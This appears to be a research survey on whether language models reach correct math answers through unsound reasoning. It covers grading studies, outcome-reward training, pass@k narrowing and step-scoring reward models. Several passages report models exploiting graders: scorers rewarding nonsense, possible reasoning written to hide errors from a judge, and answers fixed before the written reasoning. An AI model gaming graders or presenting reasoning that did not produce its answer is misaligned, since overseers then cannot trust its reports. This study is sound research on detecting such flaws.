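A model can reach the right answer by unsound steps even on a problem it has never seen. To find out how often this happens, researchers have graded the written solutions as well as the answers. Their estimates of the share of right answers that have flawed solutions range from about 1% to about 50%. Part of that range is due to differences between models and problems, but much of it is due to differences in how graders define a flaw. Some look for false steps, some for missing proofs, and some for methods that the problem's author did not intend.

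### Olympiad answers graded as proofs

*Right Is Not Enough* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives the highest estimate. The study used 146 problems with short final answers from the International Mathematical Olympiad, the preliminary contest of the China Mathematical Olympiad, and OpenMathReasoning, a dataset from NVIDIA. Two models trained with outcome rewards, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, solved the problems. Graduate students with contest experience graded the solutions using the official ones as a reference, in three rounds with a different grader each time. They counted a solution as sound only if every step followed from the problem and the earlier steps.

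| | CMO preliminary | IMO | OpenMathReasoning | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problems | 59 | 31 | 56 | 146 |
| Right answers | 52 (88.1%) | 13 (41.9%) | 52 (92.9%) | 117 (80.1%) |
| Sound solutions | 28 (47.5%) | 0 | 30 (53.6%) | 58 (39.7%) |
| Sound share of right answers | 53.8% | 0% | 57.7% | 49.6% |

By this standard, half of the right answers had flawed reasoning. Guo and colleagues also write that 57.7% of the OpenMathReasoning solutions contain flaws, but in their table 57.7% is the share of right answers with sound reasoning, which implies that 42.3% had flawed reasoning.

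One IMO problem asks for all composite numbers n such that each divisor of n divides the sum of the next two divisors. The model showed that prime powers have this property and that a product of two different primes does not. For all other numbers, it wrote only that "similar contradictions arise". Its answer, prime powers, is right, but it left out most of the proof.

Another solution rests on a guess. The problem gives f(0) = 1008 and two conditions that hold for every x:

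f(x + 4) − f(x) ≤ 2(x + 1) and f(x + 12) − f(x) ≥ 6(x + 5).

One problem gives f(0) = 1008 and, for every real x, f(x + 4) − f(x) ≤ 2(x + 1) and f(x + 12) − f(x) ≥ 6(x + 5). It asks for f(2016)/2016. The model assumed that f was quadratic, solved for the coefficients and got 504, which is right. A sound solution needs no such assumption. Adding the first inequality at x, x + 4 and x + 8 gives f(x + 12) − f(x) ≤ 6(x + 5). Together with the second inequality, this means that f increases by exactly 6(x + 5) from x to x + 12, and adding 168 such increases to f(0) gives f(2016).

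In a third example, the grading looks too harsh. A station has four passwords and each week picks one at random from the three it did not use the week before. It uses password A in week 1, and the task is to find P(7), the probability that it uses A in week 7. The model correctly derived P(n + 1) = (1 − P(n))/3 and calculated the probabilities for weeks 1 to 7 as 1, 0, 1/3, 2/9, 7/27, 20/81 and 61/243. It then checked the result with a general formula and made two sign errors that cancelled out. The graders classed the solution as flawed, although the main argument is complete without the check.

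Of the flawed solutions, 59.8% had a logical fallacy as their main error and 34.1% relied on guessing. The prompts asked for complete reasoning steps, which is a weaker requirement than a proof that no other answer is possible. The solutions averaged only about five steps, which suggests that the graders saw the short write-up that follows a reasoning model's much longer chain of thought. That chain of thought may have contained some of the missing arguments.

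### Six kinds of flaw

Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, sorted such flaws more finely. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model with an outcome reward and studied its right answers on four tests: AIME 2024, AMC 2023, MATH-500 and OlympiadBench. Four annotators helped to sort 131 flaws into six kinds:

| Kind of flaw | Example | Count |
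|---|---|---|
| Ignored precondition | Dividing by x without checking that x is not 0 | 34 |
| Numerical coincidence | Cancelling the 6s in 16/64 to get 1/4 | 22 |
| Generalising from a few cases | Testing n = 1, 2 and 3, then claiming the rule for every n | 21 |
| Miracle step | Writing the correct x = 1003 after a confused derivation that does not lead to it | 21 |
| Unverified assumption | Assuming that a triangle is equilateral, when the largest one happens to be | 18 |
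| Error that does not affect the answer | Finding x = −5 instead of 5, when the question asks for \|x\| | 15 |

Some of these errors are much worse than others. An argument that ignores a precondition may still be nearly complete, whereas a miracle step leaves the answer with no support.

In one of their examples, a point is reflected in the x-axis, moved up by 2 and then reflected in the y-axis. After six rounds the point is at (−7, −1), and the task is to find where it started. Each round takes (x, y) to (−x, 2 − y), so every two rounds return the point to where it was. Six rounds are three such pairs, so the starting point is also (−7, −1).

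The model's solution did not account for this. It worked backwards but treated each of the three operations as a whole round, so its six steps back, (7, −1), (7, −3), (7, 3), (−7, 3), (−7, 1) and (−7, −1), undid only two rounds instead of six. This gave the position after four rounds, which happens to be the same as the starting position. If the process did not return to its start every two rounds, the same mistake would normally have given a wrong answer.

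Mang and colleagues also show a solution to this problem by a second model, which was trained with scores for its reasoning. That model proved that two rounds cancel out and correctly concluded that the start and the end were the same, but then miscalculated one point in an unnecessary check. They also list this solution as a right answer with flawed reasoning, so their total includes some sound arguments with a harmless slip.

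Annotators also graded 859 right answers from the two models together. Mang and colleagues compared these grades with those of Gemini-2.5-Pro, a Google model that they used as an automatic judge:

| Test | Right answers graded | Flawed, according to people | Flawed, according to Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 316 | 14% | 30% |
| AIME 2024 | 71 | 41% | 51% |
| AMC 2023 | 236 | 45% | 52% |
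| OlympiadBench | 236 | 53% | 58% |
| All | 859 | 35% | 45% |

The human figure of 35% is close to the figure of about 30% that Ding and colleagues found. Both studies used small models. Many of the 859 solutions are repeated attempts at the same problems, so the differences between tests are less certain than they would be if each solution were for a different problem.

Lucky answers count for more when a model gets many attempts. Given 1,024 attempts at each 2024 AIME problem, the outcome-trained model reached the right answer at least once on 57.9% of problems (its pass@1024). Its verified pass@1024, which counts only problems where Gemini accepted at least one solution as both right and sound, was 26.7%. Blind guessing should do slightly better than 57.9%, so ordinary pass@1024 on AIME is very weak evidence of reasoning.

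### Where miracle steps come from

If a derivation does not lead to the answer, the model must have got the answer some other way. Mang and colleagues had the model answer without writing any reasoning and collected its 64 most probable answers. These included the right answer for 33% to 73% of problems, depending on the test. They included it for 83% of problems whose solutions had miracle steps and 63% of problems whose solutions had other flaws.

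They conclude that memorisation probably contributes. That is plausible, because in Tu and colleagues' tests the same base model could complete some of the 2024 AIME problems word for word. But a test that allows 64 candidate answers is easy to pass. For one AIME problem with the answer 809, the list included 807, 808, 809 and 810, which looks more like a good estimate than a stored answer. Also, only 21 of the classified flaws were miracle steps, so the gap between 83% and 63% is probably based on few cases.

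To see whether larger models make similar mistakes, Mang and colleagues picked 32 problems that the small model had answered correctly at least once in 32 attempts, but never soundly. Four larger models each tried every problem once, and people graded the results:

| Model | Right answers | Flawed | Flawed share |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 29 | 4 | 14% |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 27 | 8 | 30% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 26 | 11 | 42% |
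| o4-mini | 25 | 12 | 48% |

The selection favoured problems with a tempting shortcut, so these rates don't apply to an ordinary test. The numbers are also small, so 4 out of 29 is compatible with a true rate from about 4% to 32%. GPT-5 solved 25 of these problems soundly even though the small model had never done so.

The graders were also strict. In one problem about two rectangles, the points D, E, C and F lie on a line, and the graders faulted every model for not considering other orders of the points. Another problem is to count the pairs of positive numbers that satisfy an equation. Claude found the one pair by trial, tried a few others and declared it the only one. That gap is more serious because the number of pairs is the answer. Mang and colleagues add that o4-mini's very brief solutions made its reasoning hard to assess and may have raised its rate.

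### Unsound, or just not the intended method?

Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, instead checked whether a solution used the skill that the problem was meant to test. They call a right answer a "solution hack" if the model replaced an essential step with a shortcut, such as numerical search, a guessed pattern, or a formula recalled from memory where the problem called for a derivation.

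Eleven models wrote 3,528 solutions to hard problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry, and a panel of three models looked for shortcuts. No model judged its own solutions. A separate set of easy problems served as a control. These are the shares of solutions with shortcuts:

| Problems | All three subjects | Mathematics only |
|---|---|---|
| Easy: textbook problems and the two easiest levels of MATH-500 | 2.2% | 0.5% |
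| Olympiad-type contests | 28.3% | 38.3% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a collection of very hard questions | 37.4% | 41.3% |

These rates include solutions with wrong answers, although the definition concerns right answers. Among right answers to the contest and HLE problems combined, the share with shortcuts ranged from 8.2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 44.1% for GPT-4.1, a much weaker model that answered only 10.1% of the problems correctly. GPT-5.5 and Kimi K3 had similar accuracy, 48.1% and 46.9%, but shortcuts appeared in 21.0% of GPT-5.5's right answers and 11.0% of Kimi K3's.

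In Ren and colleagues' main mathematical example, the model's reasoning is sound. The problem gives a 32-digit number and asks which six consecutive primes multiply to produce it. The model took the sixth root to find that the primes must be near 200,162, tested nearby odd numbers for primality, and multiplied groups of six until one product matched. Ren and colleagues object that this search replaces the intended number theory and shows only that the candidates match the given product. But a whole number has only one factorisation into primes, so a match proves that these are the right six.

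Other examples are unsound by any definition. One model was asked for a formula for a sequence that begins 1, 3, 4, 6, 8, 9. It guessed from a few terms that the formula involved the golden ratio, and checked only that the formula fitted. Another had to find the longest tour of 1,038 points spaced evenly around a circle. It stated a formula as "known", checked it for 4, 6 and 8 points, and substituted 1,038.

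A solution can be sound or unsound whether or not it uses the intended method. When Ren and colleagues ran an ordinary step checker on solutions with right answers, it found errors in 85% of those with shortcuts and 53% of those without. There is reason to discount the search for six primes when measuring skill in number theory, but not when judging whether the model's answer is justified.

Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, used a narrower standard. They counted false statements as errors, but not plausible claims without proof. They collected 237 solutions to 79 physics questions from HLE, written by GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Physicists and AI models checked the steps, and the lead author settled disagreements. Of the 154 solutions with right answers, 24, or 16%, contained an error:

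- Eight errors were in exploratory work or were corrected before the conclusion.
- Seven were in side remarks.
- Seven were numerical or algebraic mistakes too small to change the answer.
- Two left the answer without a valid argument.

One of the last two solutions was for a problem about whether a resonance frequency of a violin goes up or down when a mute adds mass to the bridge. The model correctly answered "down", but its reason was that the amplitude, a different quantity, falls.

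By this standard, only 1.3% of right answers lacked a valid argument. Ren and colleagues found shortcuts in 5.2% of right physics answers from GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The questions and models overlap only partly, but the three figures, 1.3%, 5.2% and 16%, show how much the rate depends on the definition of unsound reasoning. Yeadon and colleagues warn that the people and models checking the steps knew the reference answers, which may have made them more likely to miss subtle errors in solutions with right answers.

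### Asking for an answer or for a proof

A model asked only for a final answer may not prove every step, so Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues (2025), in *The Open Proof Corpus*, explicitly asked for full solutions to 112 final-answer contest problems from MathArena. Former olympiad contestants then graded the reasoning in only those solutions with the right final answer, following written rules about acceptable omissions. Gemini-2.5-Pro's accuracy was 8% lower when the reasoning also had to be correct, and that of OpenAI's o3 was almost 30% lower. Some right answers therefore had faulty support even when the prompt asked for a full solution, but the rate varied greatly between these two strong models of the same period.

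Ren and colleagues tested the effect of instructions directly, on contest and HLE problems, with GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They tried four instructions against shortcuts, each of which also let the model decline to answer. These are the mathematics results for the mildest and the strictest:

| Instruction | Right answers | Right answers without shortcuts | Declined to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
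| Solve step by step | 52.8% | 41.8% | 0% |
| Only reasoning that establishes the answer earns credit; exhaustive search is allowed where it is the intended method | 51.5% | 44.6% | 15.0% |
| Choose a method first, avoid search and guessing, and mark any step that is a guess | 44.0% | 40.6% | 27.7% |

Ren and colleagues give different figures in their introduction than in their table for the effect of the strictest instruction on a hard mathematics subset. In the introduction, accuracy falls from 50.6% to 37.3%, and accuracy without shortcuts falls from 41.2% to 35.2%. In both sets of figures, the instruction removes between 7 and 8 points of right answers that used shortcuts. It also lowers accuracy without shortcuts, by 1.2 points in the table and 6.0 in the introduction.

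Ren and colleagues conclude that much of the lost score had come from shortcuts rather than successful reasoning. Results under the strictest instruction can't establish that, because the instruction also forbids some sound methods. For example, it rules out solving the six-primes problem by search, even though a search proves the answer.

The milder instruction lowered accuracy by only 1.3 points and raised right answers without shortcuts by 2.8 points. Under another instruction, an answer earned no credit unless the reasoning proved that it was the only possible one. On the contest mathematics problems alone, this instruction raised right answers without shortcuts from 51.9% to 56.2%. The models could evidently derive some answers that they would otherwise have reached by a shortcut, so their use of shortcuts on those problems depended more on the prompt than on their ability.

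### How reliable the graders are

Graders don't always agree about whether a solution is sound. The judges in *The Open Proof Corpus* agreed on 90.4% of the proofs that two of them graded, and most disagreements came from errors that one judge overlooked. In Yeadon and colleagues' study, the physicists and the AI models agreed 79.3% of the time on whether a solution contained an error.

Automatic judges vary more. Guo and colleagues tested seven models on finding flawed solutions and proofs, and the models' F1 scores ranged from 53% to 83%. Yeadon and colleagues asked eight models to tell sound from flawed solutions when the final answer was right. On a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect judgement scores 1, the models averaged 0.59. Telling them the correct answer raised the average only to 0.60, although it made them much better at spotting errors in solutions with wrong answers.

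The Gemini judge that Mang and colleagues used missed only 9 of 304 flawed solutions, but it wrongly rejected 93 of 555 sound ones. Such false rejections inflate the estimated share of flawed solutions most when flaws are rare. On MATH-500, the judge's estimate was 30%, more than twice the human estimate of 14%.

Ren and colleagues' panel has a similar problem. Experts labelled 300 solutions, and on those the panel caught 61% of the shortcuts and wrongly flagged 17% of the other solutions. Because it missed more shortcuts than it wrongly flagged, Ren and colleagues describe all of their rates as lower bounds. But that depends on how common shortcuts are. If the true rate is h, the panel should flag

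0.61h + 0.17(1 − h)

of solutions. This is less than h only when h is above about 30%. Shortcuts probably are that common in hard mathematics. When Ren and colleagues used the expert labels to correct an earlier single-judge version of the detector, its estimate for the three strongest models rose from 31% to about 37%. The 8.2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro's right answers, however, could easily be too high.

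The error rates probably also change with difficulty. The panel flagged only 2.2% of solutions to easy problems, so its false-alarm rate there must be far below 17%. The expert sample was presumably harder to judge because Ren and colleagues deliberately filled it with suspicious solutions.

### From hard problems to saturated tests

Shortcuts and flaws seem to be less common on easy problems, where a model has less need of a shortcut. On the easy mathematics problems in Ren and colleagues' study, which came from the two lowest levels of MATH-500, the models answered 99.5% correctly and the panel flagged 0.5% of solutions. The small models that Mang and colleagues studied also had far fewer flaws on MATH-500 than on the harder tests.

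Models with high final-answer scores can still reason unsoundly. In Guo and colleagues' study, the models answered 88.1% of the CMO preliminary problems and 92.9% of the OpenMathReasoning problems correctly, but the graders found flaws in 46% and 42% of those right answers. Part of the explanation is that the graders required a proof, which can be much harder than finding the answer. Complete solutions can therefore remain hard on a contest where final-answer scores are nearly saturated.

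The form of the answer may also affect how often models take shortcuts. Ren and colleagues found shortcuts in only 16% of solutions on PHYBench, a hard physics test that asks for formulas, compared with 42% on HLE mathematics. They suggest that whole numbers are easier to search for and check than formulas. If so, shortcuts may be more common on AIME, where answers are whole numbers, than the difficulty of the problems would suggest.

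None of these studies graded the latest models' solutions to an AIME on which those models score 97% or more. The closest evidence is the 8% and almost 30% from *The Open Proof Corpus*, which asked for full solutions to contest problems but tested models released in 2025. At those rates, between 68% and 89% of the solutions from a model that scores 97% would have both a right answer and sound reasoning. Newer models may do better, but in Ren and colleagues' main comparison, Claude Opus 4.8 used shortcuts in 38.2% of its solutions, up from 20.9% for Opus 4.7.

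### Whether the reward is to blame

Guo and colleagues attribute their results to outcome rewards, but they did not grade the same models before reinforcement learning or compare them with models trained differently. Ren and colleagues only conjecture that shortcuts are a sensible strategy for a model rewarded for every right answer, and they say that testing this would require a controlled training experiment. Mang and colleagues compared two kinds of reward but did not audit the base model.

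Models also write flawed solutions without an outcome reward, as Uesato and colleagues found with a model trained only to imitate human solutions. On AIME problems, *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) reports a much higher rate of right answers with flawed solutions for general-purpose models than for models specialised in mathematics. In one case, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct answered an AIME problem correctly without any intermediate calculations. Such habits could come from the base model, from imitation or from the reward, and only comparing the same model's solutions before and after reinforcement learning can separate these causes.

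## Does answer-only training make reasoning better or worse?

Researchers have compared models before and after reinforcement learning to see whether the outcome reward causes flawed reasoning. Their results look contradictory. Training seems to make models reach correct answers through sound reasoning more often, but it can narrow the range of problems they can solve. On some tasks, the trained model also stops relying on the reasoning it writes.

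### One attempt or hundreds

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) measured pass@k with up to 1,024 attempts at each problem. They compared base models of 7 to 32 billion parameters with versions that other researchers had trained with RLVR, mostly using GRPO. With one attempt per problem, the trained models scored higher on all six mathematics tests. With tens or hundreds of attempts, the base models caught up and then overtook them.

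An example with two problems shows how this can happen. Suppose a base model solves each problem in 2% of its attempts, and training raises this to 60% on the first but lowers it to zero on the second. Average accuracy rises from 2% to 30%, but average pass@256 falls from 99% to 50%. The base model's pass@256 is 1 − 0.98^256, or 99%, on both problems, while the trained model's is 100% on the first and 0% on the second.

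Yue and colleagues saw a milder version of this in a training run of their own. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on 2,000 problems from Omni-MATH, a collection of olympiad-level problems, and tested it on 821 others:

| Training steps | pass@1, training problems | pass@1, test problems | pass@256, training problems | pass@256, test problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 10.2% | 67.2% | 69.1% |
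| 150 | 26.1% | 25.1% | 66.3% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 27.1% | 65.3% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 28.3% | 64.3% | 63.9% |

After step 150, the model improved mostly on the training problems. Its accuracy rose by another 16 points on those and by 3 points on the test problems, while its pass@256 on the test problems fell by more than 4 points. This loss took time to appear. In a comparison of six algorithms, in which GRPO had run for only 150 steps, three had a slightly higher pass@256 than the base model on the test problems.

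On the 2024 AIME, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. The version trained with GRPO solved 19, all among those 23. The base model also gave high probabilities to the trained model's solutions, though this check covered only two problems. Yue and colleagues conclude that RLVR makes a model more likely to use solutions it could already produce and does not add new ones. Imitation can add them, since a model trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions stayed well ahead of its base model no matter how many attempts both had.

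In the idealised calculation for a single problem, training makes every right solution more likely, so it can't narrow the range of problems a model can solve. In practice, a model gets few chances to learn from problems it seldom solves. If it solves a problem 1% of the time, a group of 8 solutions, the size that Yue and colleagues used, contains a right answer only 7.7% of the time. In all other groups every reward is 0, and updates from other problems can eliminate the rare right solutions.

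Larger groups should help, and pass@k did improve slightly when Yue and colleagues raised the group size to 32, though that run was also shorter. Adding a small KL penalty left pass@1 about the same but made pass@128 much lower. When Yue and colleagues made the trained model's sampling as varied as the base model's, the trained model improved a little but still fell behind at large k, so the similarity of its solutions doesn't fully explain the problem.

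### Counting only sound solutions

A model given hundreds of attempts is also more likely to reach a correct answer by luck. Wen and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with verified pass@k, which requires sound reasoning as well as a correct answer. They tested Qwen2.5-32B and DAPO-Qwen-32B, which ByteDance and Tsinghua University had trained from it with a variant of GRPO on about 17,000 problems with whole-number answers. Yue and colleagues had tested the same two models on the 2024 AIME and found that the trained one scored far higher with few attempts but lower with many.

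Wen and colleagues found the same reversal when they checked only the answers. When they also required sound reasoning, the trained model stayed ahead of the base model on both the 2024 and the 2025 AIME for every number of attempts up to 1,024. Its lead was larger on the 2025 exam, which is newer than the base model's training data.

One of the base model's lucky answers was to a 2024 AIME problem about rhombuses ABCD whose corners lie on the hyperbola x²/20 − y²/24 = 1 and whose diagonals cross at the origin. The task is to find the greatest number that is less than BD² for every such rhombus. The model assumed that the rhombus was a square, for which BD² would be 960. It then placed a corner at (a/2, a/2), where a is the length of the diagonal, making the corner √2 times as far from the centre as it should be. This second error halved the result to 480, the correct answer to the problem.

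On a tetrahedron problem, the base model wrote down a wrong volume formula and a wrong determinant, evaluated neither, and still gave the correct answer, 104. That looks more like recall than a lucky guess, but verified pass@k excludes this answer too.

An 8-billion-parameter model, DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, judged whether the reasoning was sound. It checked each solution three times, and Wen and colleagues plotted the results for solutions that passed at least once, at least twice, and all three times. They also inspected difficult cases by hand. Wrong acceptances can still add up over many attempts. If a model is right by luck in 50 of 1,024 attempts and the judge accepts 5% of such solutions, the chance that at least one passes is 92%. But this should mostly help the base model, which has more lucky answers, so it can't easily explain the trained model's lead. Wrong rejections might explain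 part of the lead, because Wen and colleagues instructed the judge to treat missing steps as errors, so a base model's solution could fail because it was brief.

Yue and colleagues had expected this objection and checked by hand some solutions to 2024 AIME problems that a model solved in fewer than 5% of its attempts. Excluding one unclear case, the base model had at least one sound solution to five of six such problems, and the trained model to four of six. These numbers are too small to compare the two models. The check also left out the problems where lucky answers matter most, because Yue and colleagues had already removed 12 of the 30 AIME problems that were easy to guess.

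Their results on programming are a better reply. A program can hardly pass a full set of tests by luck, yet the base models still overtook the trained ones at large k, so lucky answers can't explain every case of narrowing. But Wen and colleagues found lasting gains for two other RLVR models on LiveCodeBench, one of the same programming benchmarks. Whether the range narrows seems to depend on the model and how its developers trained it.

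The gains Wen and colleagues found in mathematics were also limited. On MATH-500 and AMC, training added little at large k because the base model could already produce sound solutions given enough attempts. On these tests, RLVR mainly makes a model more reliable at problems it could already solve. Wen and colleagues also tested a 7-billion-parameter model that had learned to imitate DeepSeek-R1 before RLVR. The trained version had no clear lead at large k on either AIME, even when the reasoning was checked. They suspect that imitation had already taught the model most of what an outcome reward could.

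### Accuracy rises faster than soundness

Wen and colleagues also repeated the DAPO training to track how the model's reasoning changed. Their model reached about 44% on the 2024 AIME, below the original's 50%. They called a training problem easy if the base model solved it at least once in 64 attempts. They report that after 180 steps, the model answered most of the easy problems correctly nearly every time, but a substantial share of those correct answers still had flawed reasoning.

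The share of right answers with sound reasoning kept rising, but slowly. On the training problems where accuracy reached almost 100%, the median problem still had flawed reasoning in about 30% of its right answers after 400 steps. Those problems were saturated by then, so the outcome reward could do little to remove the remaining flaws. On hard problems, too, accuracy rose faster than that share.

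This is still an improvement over the base model. The average sound share rose throughout training on both easy and hard problems, and verified pass@k on the 2024 AIME improved within the first 20 steps. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that the model may instead have learned to write reasoning whose errors the judge could not find. But the judge's verdicts did not affect the reward, so training did not directly reward the model for fooling the judge.

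Wen and colleagues also ran an experiment that relied less on the judge. They collected solutions from different stages of training and trained new copies of the base model to imitate them. Copies trained on solutions from later stages were more accurate on the AIME, and those trained on the finished DAPO model's solutions matched its accuracy. However, even among solutions in which the judge had found errors, later ones helped more. The copies may therefore have learned useful habits, such as checking intermediate results, as well as sounder arguments.

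Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025), in *Local Coherence or Global Validity?*, also found fewer errors after training, but their evidence is much weaker. They trained the small model Qwen2.5-0.5B on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and had GPT-4o look for errors in solutions with right answers. On problems the model solved both before and after training, the share with an error-free solution rose to as much as 96%. On problems only the trained model solved, the share rose from 0% to about 85%, but it started at 0% because they counted every wrong answer as incoherent.

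GPT-4o was also poor at identifying errors. It labelled 57.8% of a hand-labelled set correctly, but always answering "no error" would have scored 50%, because half the set contained no errors. Samineni and colleagues caution that a solution can be free of local errors without being a valid argument.

### Whether the answer depends on the reasoning

Even a sound argument may have played no part in producing the answer. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, use two measures to study this. The first, causal importance, captures how much the model's answer changes when they cut the reasoning short. Let p_k be the probability that the model gives its final answer after only the first k tokens of its reasoning, and let T be the total number of tokens. The score is

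(1/T) · [JS(p₁, p_T) + JS(p₂, p_T) + … + JS(p_T, p_T)].

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which here measures how far apart two probabilities are and is 0 when they are equal. If the model's probability of giving its answer is 90% from the first token onwards, the score is 0. If that probability stays at 10% until the very end and then jumps to 90%, the score is about 0.53 with logarithms to base 2. Wang and colleagues' method for detecting leaked answers relies on the same idea.

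The second measure, sufficiency, is whether a reader could recover the answer from the reasoning alone. Yu and colleagues delete the answer from the reasoning and have another model, GPT-4o-mini, draw a conclusion from what remains, once with the question and once without it. The solution scores 1 if the two conclusions agree and 0 if they don't. A solution with missing steps can still score 1, so a low score is more informative than a high one.

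Neither measure is a test of soundness, as the 2^24 problem shows:

| Solution | Sound | Causally important | Sufficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counts the divisors of 24 and gets 7 from the count | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Recalls 7, then writes out the correct count | Yes | No | Yes |
| Counts a list that includes 10 and leaves out 3 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Recalls 7 and writes only a vague plan | No | No | No |

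Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B with an outcome reward on 40 tasks from ReasoningGym, a collection of automatically generated problems. Causal importance fell on 19 tasks and sufficiency on 17. On 18 tasks, causal importance ended below 0.1, which means the model's answer was largely fixed before it began to reason. Both measures rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 points.

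On many of these tasks, the model did not need written reasoning. Yu and colleagues repeated the training with an instruction to answer directly. On tasks where both measures had ended below 0.15, answering directly was about 5 points more accurate on average. On the others, writing out the reasoning was more accurate by about 18 points. In one extreme case, a Llama model trained on a number puzzle called futoshiki ended up writing "reasoning process here", the placeholder text from its instructions, instead of any reasoning.

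Most of the 40 tasks are puzzles or simple manipulations, such as rotating a matrix, sorting words or solving a small sudoku. The results differed for contest mathematics. When Yu and colleagues trained the model on the hardest level of MATH, causal importance rose from 0.23 to 0.51, sufficiency from 0.23 to 0.42, and accuracy from 11% to 56%. A likely reason is that a model can rotate a small matrix without writing anything down but needs to write out the intermediate steps of a long problem. On long problems, the outcome reward therefore favours reasoning that the model uses.

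The effect of answer-only training also depends on how the model reasons beforehand. Tasks with low scores before training tended to have low scores afterward. Yu and colleagues took eight tasks on which both scores had ended near zero, and first trained the model to imitate 64 explanations by OpenAI's o3-mini, without the final answers. After the same outcome-reward training, causal importance was about 0.4 instead of 0.05, and sufficiency was about 0.65 instead of less than 0.1. Rewarding the two scores directly also improved them. An outcome reward can thus preserve useful reasoning the model already has, but it often fails to create such reasoning on tasks that don't require it.

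The results also varied with model size. A 1.5-billion-parameter model ended with low scores on both measures for most tasks, while sufficiency generally improved for a 7-billion-parameter model.

### Longer training and a look inside the model

Longer training might help a model find new solutions as well as make existing ones more likely. In ProRL (prolonged reinforcement learning), Liu, Diao and colleagues at NVIDIA combined a long training run with a KL penalty and periodically reset the penalty's reference model. According to Tu and colleagues, the ProRL team reported solutions that sampling from the base model alone did not reach, with the largest gains where the base model was weakest. Wen and colleagues note that the ProRL team acknowledged some loss in pass@k. ProRL produced Nemotron-Research-Reasoning, one of the models whose gains on the 2024 AIME held up when Tu and colleagues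 retested them.

Tu and colleagues also cite a study of theorem proving, where a program checks every step, so lucky answers are not a concern. The study found that GRPO tends to reinforce solutions that are already likely. Adding a reward for unlikely but correct solutions, together with more training, improved results over many attempts. This suggests that some of the narrowing comes from the algorithm and is avoidable. But Tu and colleagues cite a theoretical analysis in which RLVR tends to lose more solutions than it gains.

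Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, found no narrowing in a small model. They tested copies of OLMo-2-1B that its developers had saved between steps 200 and 2,600 of RLVR. On GSM8K, pass@1 rose from 58.0% to 61.3% and pass@256 from 94.5% to 96.9%. The increase in pass@256 is only 3 of 128 problems. The first copy had already gone through 200 steps of RLVR, so the comparison does not include the model before RLVR.

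Bangera and Gupta then looked for changes inside the model. They planted arithmetic errors in its correct solutions and trained simple classifiers, called probes, to detect the errors from the network's internal activations. On a scale from 0.5 (guessing) to 1 (perfect detection), the probes for one type of error scored between 0.80 and 0.84 at all 13 stages of training, and the variation was within the margin of error. Another probe, which distinguished early copies of the model from late ones, scored 0.93 at the final answer but little better than chance at the reasoning steps.

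Bangera and Gupta conclude that RLVR changes the model's output but not its thinking, which goes further than their evidence. A model could represent arithmetic errors the same way throughout training and still learn to make fewer of them or choose better methods. They did not grade the written solutions for soundness, so their results don't conflict with the gains Wen and colleagues found.

### How the results fit together

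Soundness, the range of problems a model can solve and its dependence on the written reasoning are different quantities, and training can raise one while lowering another. In the two-problem example, suppose that half of the base model's right answers and 80% of the trained model's are sound. The share of attempts that are both right and sound rises from 1% to 24%, but verified pass@256 falls from 92% to 50% because the trained model never solves the second problem. The trained model might also know the answer to the first problem in advance and write a sound argument for it afterwards, in which case it would also depend less on the written reasoning.

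In contest mathematics, most of the evidence on soundness and dependence suggests that answer-only training improves reasoning. That evidence comes from only a few models, and the soundness results rely heavily on one small judge. The evidence on range is more mixed, and long training on a small set of problems seems most likely to narrow range.

The outcome reward is probably not the original source of most unsound solutions to contest problems. In the run that Wen and colleagues studied, the reward made flawed reasoning less common than it was before training but did not eliminate it. The case against the reward is stronger for puzzles that a model can solve without writing out its reasoning, because training often made the written reasoning on these puzzles less useful than it was at the start.

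## Do rewards for the reasoning itself work better?

Once nearly all of a model's answers are right, an outcome reward can no longer separate sound solutions from unsound ones, but a process reward still can if its grader is reliable. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) shows this difference outside mathematics, in a setting where explicit rules determine each decision and a program can compute the true reasons for it. When an answer-only checker ranked faithful explanations against unfaithful ones, its error rate was 50.4%, no better than chance.

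Mathematical solutions don't come with such an exact record of the reasons, so researchers either train a model to grade the reasoning or have the solver write its argument in a formal language that a program can check. Model graders have improved reasoning in some experiments, but a model in training can learn to exploit them.

### Scoring each step

A step-scoring model, or process reward model, scores each step of a solution, usually between 0 and 1, based on the problem and the solution up to that step. Developers combine these scores into one reward. *Reward Under Attack* (Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues, 2026) studied two designs. Skywork's scorer estimates the chance that the solution will succeed, so the study used the last step's score as the reward. Qwen's scorer looks for the first error, so the study used the lowest score of any step.

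Such models sometimes give high scores to nonsense. *Causal Reward Adjustment* (Song, Song and colleagues, 2025) shows a solution whose third step requires 5 ≤ x ≤ −5 and 4 ≤ y ≤ −4. No numbers satisfy these conditions, but the scorer gave the step 0.973. The model was answering a question, not being trained, and the scorer was ranking partial solutions so that a search could continue the best ones. The search ended in a wrong answer. Song and colleagues think scorers learn to recognise style. If steps with certain phrases or lengths usually have good labels in the training data, a scorer can do well by detecting those features instead of checking the logic.

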